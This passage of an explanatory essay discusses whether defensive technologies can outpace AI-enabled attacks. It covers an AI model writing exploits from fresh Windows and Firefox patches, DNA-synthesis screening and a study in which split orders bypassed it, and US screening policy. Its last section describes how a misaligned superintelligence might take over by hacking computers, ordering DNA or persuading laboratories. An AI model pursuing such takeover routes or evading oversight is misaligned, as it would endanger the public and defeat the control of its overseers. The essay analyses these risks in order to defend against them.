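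Carlini and colleagues expect the balance to shift in the way Garfinkel and Dafoe described. Their precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. When fuzzers became common, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws, and attackers did. But fuzzers are now an essential tool for defenders. The researchers think AI will eventually favour defenders too, partly because developers can use it to remove bugs before releasing new code. They also warn that the transition may be "tumultuous", and that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly.

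In about a month, Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to find thousands of software flaws that they classed as high or critical severity. One would let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had been there for 27 years. About a thousand searches of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

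Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. When Anthropic announced the project, developers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Many of the discoveries were only weeks old, and developers have presumably fixed many more since then, but the figure shows that the delay is in checking and patching. Anthropic pays security professionals to check each serious flaw before reporting it, so that it doesn't overwhelm volunteer developers with false alarms. Somebody then has to write a patch that doesn't break anything else.

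The professionals gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of the 198 reports they checked. This agreement is high enough that Anthropic may eventually relax the human review, which would remove one delay but add to the developers' backlog of reports.

In the 100-flaw example, if both sides find 90 per cent of the flaws and defenders fix everything they find, attackers can use nine flaws. If defenders fix only 1 per cent of what they find, attackers can use about 89.

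### Hours to attack, weeks to patch

Even after a patch is finished, attackers can study it before everyone installs it. AI has made this delay much more dangerous. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* reported an experiment in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview recent patches for Firefox and the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The researchers chose flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. It produced its first demonstration of an attack on Windows within 31 minutes. It crashed the computer using 18 of the 21 Windows flaws and wrote eight distinct exploits, the slowest taking about 5.7 hours. It also wrote working exploits for 8 of the 18 Firefox patches.

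The Windows exploits cost roughly $2,000 each. Axios says this kind of work used to take weeks, while defenders still have to test each patch and often shut systems down to install it. Most cyberattacks already use known but unpatched flaws, so faster exploitation probably matters more than the discovery of new flaws, at least for ordinary businesses.

A project like Glasswing could therefore make some people less safe for a while. Each patch it leads to also gives attackers a clue about the flaw being fixed, and a hospital with a small IT department may install the patch months after a bank does. Fixing the flaws is still worthwhile, because attackers would find many of them anyway, but this risk is a reason to use more of the lead time for automatic updates and for replacing equipment that nobody can update.

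The lead was also short. Axios reported in the same article that some open-source models were already finding bugs at about Mythos Preview's level, about two months after Anthropic announced it. Finding bugs is easier than exploiting them, so these models may not have been as good at attacks, but two months is still very little time for the world to update its computers.

### Defences against a virus that spreads by itself

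Amodei thinks defenders have a better chance of keeping up in computer security than in biology, where a virus spreads by itself and can do much of its damage before governments organise a response.

Suppose 100 people have a new virus and infections double every four days. A vaccine is ready after 100 days, a little under a third of the time it took for COVID. By then infections would have doubled 25 times, to more than 3 billion. A real epidemic would slow well before that, as people stayed at home or became immune, but even a vaccine developed at record speed could arrive after most of the harm.

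Amodei wants to work on several defences anyway:

- monitoring that detects an outbreak early
- cleaner indoor air, including far-UVC light
- vaccines that developers can adapt quickly to a new virus, as they can with mRNA vaccines
- better masks and other protective equipment
- treatments and vaccines prepared in advance for the likeliest threats

Early detection is useful mainly because it gives others more time to respond. With the same four-day doubling time, noticing an outbreak at 100 infections instead of 10,000 gains about 27 days. Those days are valuable if a response is ready, but they help little if officials spend them arguing about what to do.

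Far-UVC is ultraviolet light, usually with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, that can inactivate viruses and bacteria in the air. It penetrates skin and eyes much less deeply than ordinary germ-killing ultraviolet, so people might be able to stay in the room while the lamps are on. If each infected person would normally infect three others on average, preventing 70 per cent of transmission lowers that average to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks.

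Germicidal lamps already installed in ceilings answer part of Amodei's argument, because they work automatically against a virus that spreads by itself, even before anyone has identified it. They wouldn't stop every infection, since people also catch diseases at home or by touch, and somebody would have to pay for a very large number of them before any attack.

Lamps and masks are also hard to turn into weapons. Research on fast vaccines is easier to misuse because it draws on the same knowledge of viruses that an attacker would want. A government following Sandbrink and colleagues could therefore fund air cleaning heavily with little risk and be more careful about which vaccine research it published.

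Amodei supports using AI to improve these defences, but expects little from them in the near term. Until the balance changes, he thinks society will have to rely mostly on prevention.

### Checking who orders DNA

One way to prevent an attack is to check orders for synthetic DNA. Researchers can order custom DNA online for work on vaccines and cancer treatments, but it could also help someone produce a pathogen. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, the price of synthetic DNA has fallen more than a thousandfold since researchers first assembled an infectious virus from it in 2002, and the number of people with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands.

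Screening has two parts. The supplier compares the order with a database of dangerous sequences and, if it finds a match, investigates the customer before deciding whether to make the DNA. The comparison has to avoid stopping ordinary research, since dangerous organisms share plenty of DNA with harmless ones. The same paper describes a system that searches for this set of sequences:

(controlled sequences + predicted working variants) − sequences also found in harmless organisms

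Adding the variants makes it harder to evade the system by changing a few letters, and subtracting the harmless sequences reduces false alarms.

*How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, calls synthetic DNA the best place to interrupt an attack because almost every way of engineering a pandemic virus depends on it and only a few suppliers make the more complex pieces.

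Many suppliers already screen orders, but in the United States they have done so mostly voluntarily. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, points out that screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the customer.

### What the test orders showed

Amodei slightly overstates a study's finding when he says that 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) ordered separate pieces of DNA that no regulation covered individually. Together, the pieces would have been enough for a skilled person to recreate the virus. The researchers conclude that the law should treat such pieces as it treats the whole.

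Twelve of the companies belonged to the industry's screening consortium, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The consortium called the study misleading, saying that its members had carried out their checks correctly and that the companies knew the orders came from well-known laboratories at MIT.

This is a fair objection to treating the result as a failure rate, since a stranger with no laboratory might have had much more trouble getting the pieces. But if the companies followed the rules and still sent them, the rules were inadequate, as Edison and colleagues argued.

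### A letter to Congress and a policy for grant holders

On 4 June 2026, scientists, security experts and company leaders asked Congress to make screening mandatory (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The signatories include Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Suleyman, several DNA manufacturers, and Sayash Kapoor, who doubts that AI will transform the world as quickly as Amodei expects. They write that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI" and concede that the evidence on AI's present contribution to biological risk is mixed.

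They want suppliers to check both orders and customers, and they want the same rules to apply to machines that make DNA in a laboratory. They also ask suppliers to keep records, so that investigators can trace a threat even if no single order looked suspicious.

Congress hasn't yet done this. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had already proposed the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Cotton introduced in January. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). On 20 July the House passed a different bill, *H.R. 3029* (2026), which would help develop voluntary standards and impose no new mandate, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*.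 House members introduced another bill on synthesis security on 31 August, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as still in committee.

The White House went further on 5 November, issuing a policy that requires anyone with federal funding for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters and verify their customers. Laboratory machines must block any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. Government testers will also try to get past the screening, which should give better evidence of whether it works than companies' own assurances. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

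But it doesn't cover people who buy DNA with private money, as a terrorist probably would. NTI hopes that Congress will close this gap soon after its next term begins in January 2027. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

Screening can be useful even if some suppliers don't take part. IFP estimates that about 80 per cent of them need to participate for the risk to fall meaningfully. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target of more than 80 per cent by 2030, but adds that an attacker must not be able to tell which suppliers are lax. If four in five suppliers would catch a dangerous order and the attacker has to guess, his first attempt has a four in five chance of failing and may alert the police. The four give no protection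 if he knows to order from the fifth.

### Guessing which technologies will protect people

Developing protective technologies first is difficult because nobody can reliably predict what a technology will do. The bird flu experiments were supposed to help health officials prepare for a pandemic, but the American government now treats such work as too dangerous to fund. Fuzzers seemed to threaten defenders but ended up helping them. A vaccine could even encourage a government to launch a biological attack, if it planned to vaccinate its own soldiers first.

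In his original paper, for example, Bostrom argued that it would be better to develop superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could help people defend themselves against the nanotechnology, but not the other way round. That may be right, but it means promoting superintelligence, which many people who worry about AI now want to delay more than any other technology.

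Sandbrink and colleagues accept that prediction is sometimes impossible, but they argue that people can often act later, once a technology has begun to spread and its effects are clearer. Several cases also need little foresight. Cleaner air in schools, for example, would prevent ordinary illness even if no attack ever came, and it is hard to imagine how it would help a terrorist. Prediction is hardest for broad research, including most work that makes AI more capable, so the plan is easier to apply to air-disinfecting lamps than to language models.

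AI could also undermine protections that work today. Gammack notes that most screening systems flag sequences that resemble known threats, while AI may be able to design sequences that work the same way but look different. Screening then has to improve as the design tools do, so someone has to keep funding it even when it appears to be working.

### Rivals who ignore the order

A company or country can also refuse to wait. If Anthropic gives a model only to defenders at first while a rival releases a similar one to everyone, defenders lose their head start. A government might prefer to keep the software flaws it finds for spying rather than report them.

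Protections that are already installed work even if rival developers don't cooperate, though. A computer patched against a flaw resists attacks on it whichever company's model the attacker uses, and a germicidal lamp works on a virus from any country. This makes building protections much more reliable than delaying dangerous capabilities, which requires most of the leading developers to take part.

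Trade could also spread some protections without a treaty. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could lead foreign DNA suppliers to adopt screening so that they can keep selling to American customers. This is plausible for suppliers that want those customers, but it wouldn't affect suppliers that don't, or governments with their own synthesis equipment.

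### Defence against a misaligned superintelligence

Patches and vaccines protect against particular kinds of attack. A superintelligence trying to take over could look for attacks its opponents had failed to guard against, including methods nobody had thought of. In the 100-flaw example, defenders have almost no chance of finding such a method, so searching harder for familiar flaws doesn't help, and there may be no equivalent of a vaccine against unknown methods.

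Giving defenders the model first doesn't help either if the model itself is the attacker, because they would be the first people in danger. Early access works against misuse because in that case the model is dangerous mainly when malicious people use it.

Ordinary defences would still make a takeover harder for an AI that was only somewhat more capable than people. Such an AI might need to break into computers, order DNA or persuade a laboratory to help, and stronger security would block some of those routes. How much this helps depends on how far the AI's abilities exceed its defenders', and nobody knows how large that gap must be before the defences stop working.

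The better answer is to rely on what Sandbrink and colleagues call safety technologies, which make the AI itself less dangerous. These include methods for training an AI to have the intended goals, detecting deception, and stopping the AI when it misbehaves. Developers would have to finish this work before they built superintelligence. Today's models can help with the research, so faster AI progress brings better assistants but leaves less time to use them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that any AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. If they are wrong, Amodei's proposed limits on how fast AI can improve itself could lengthen the period when models are useful for this research but too weak to take over.
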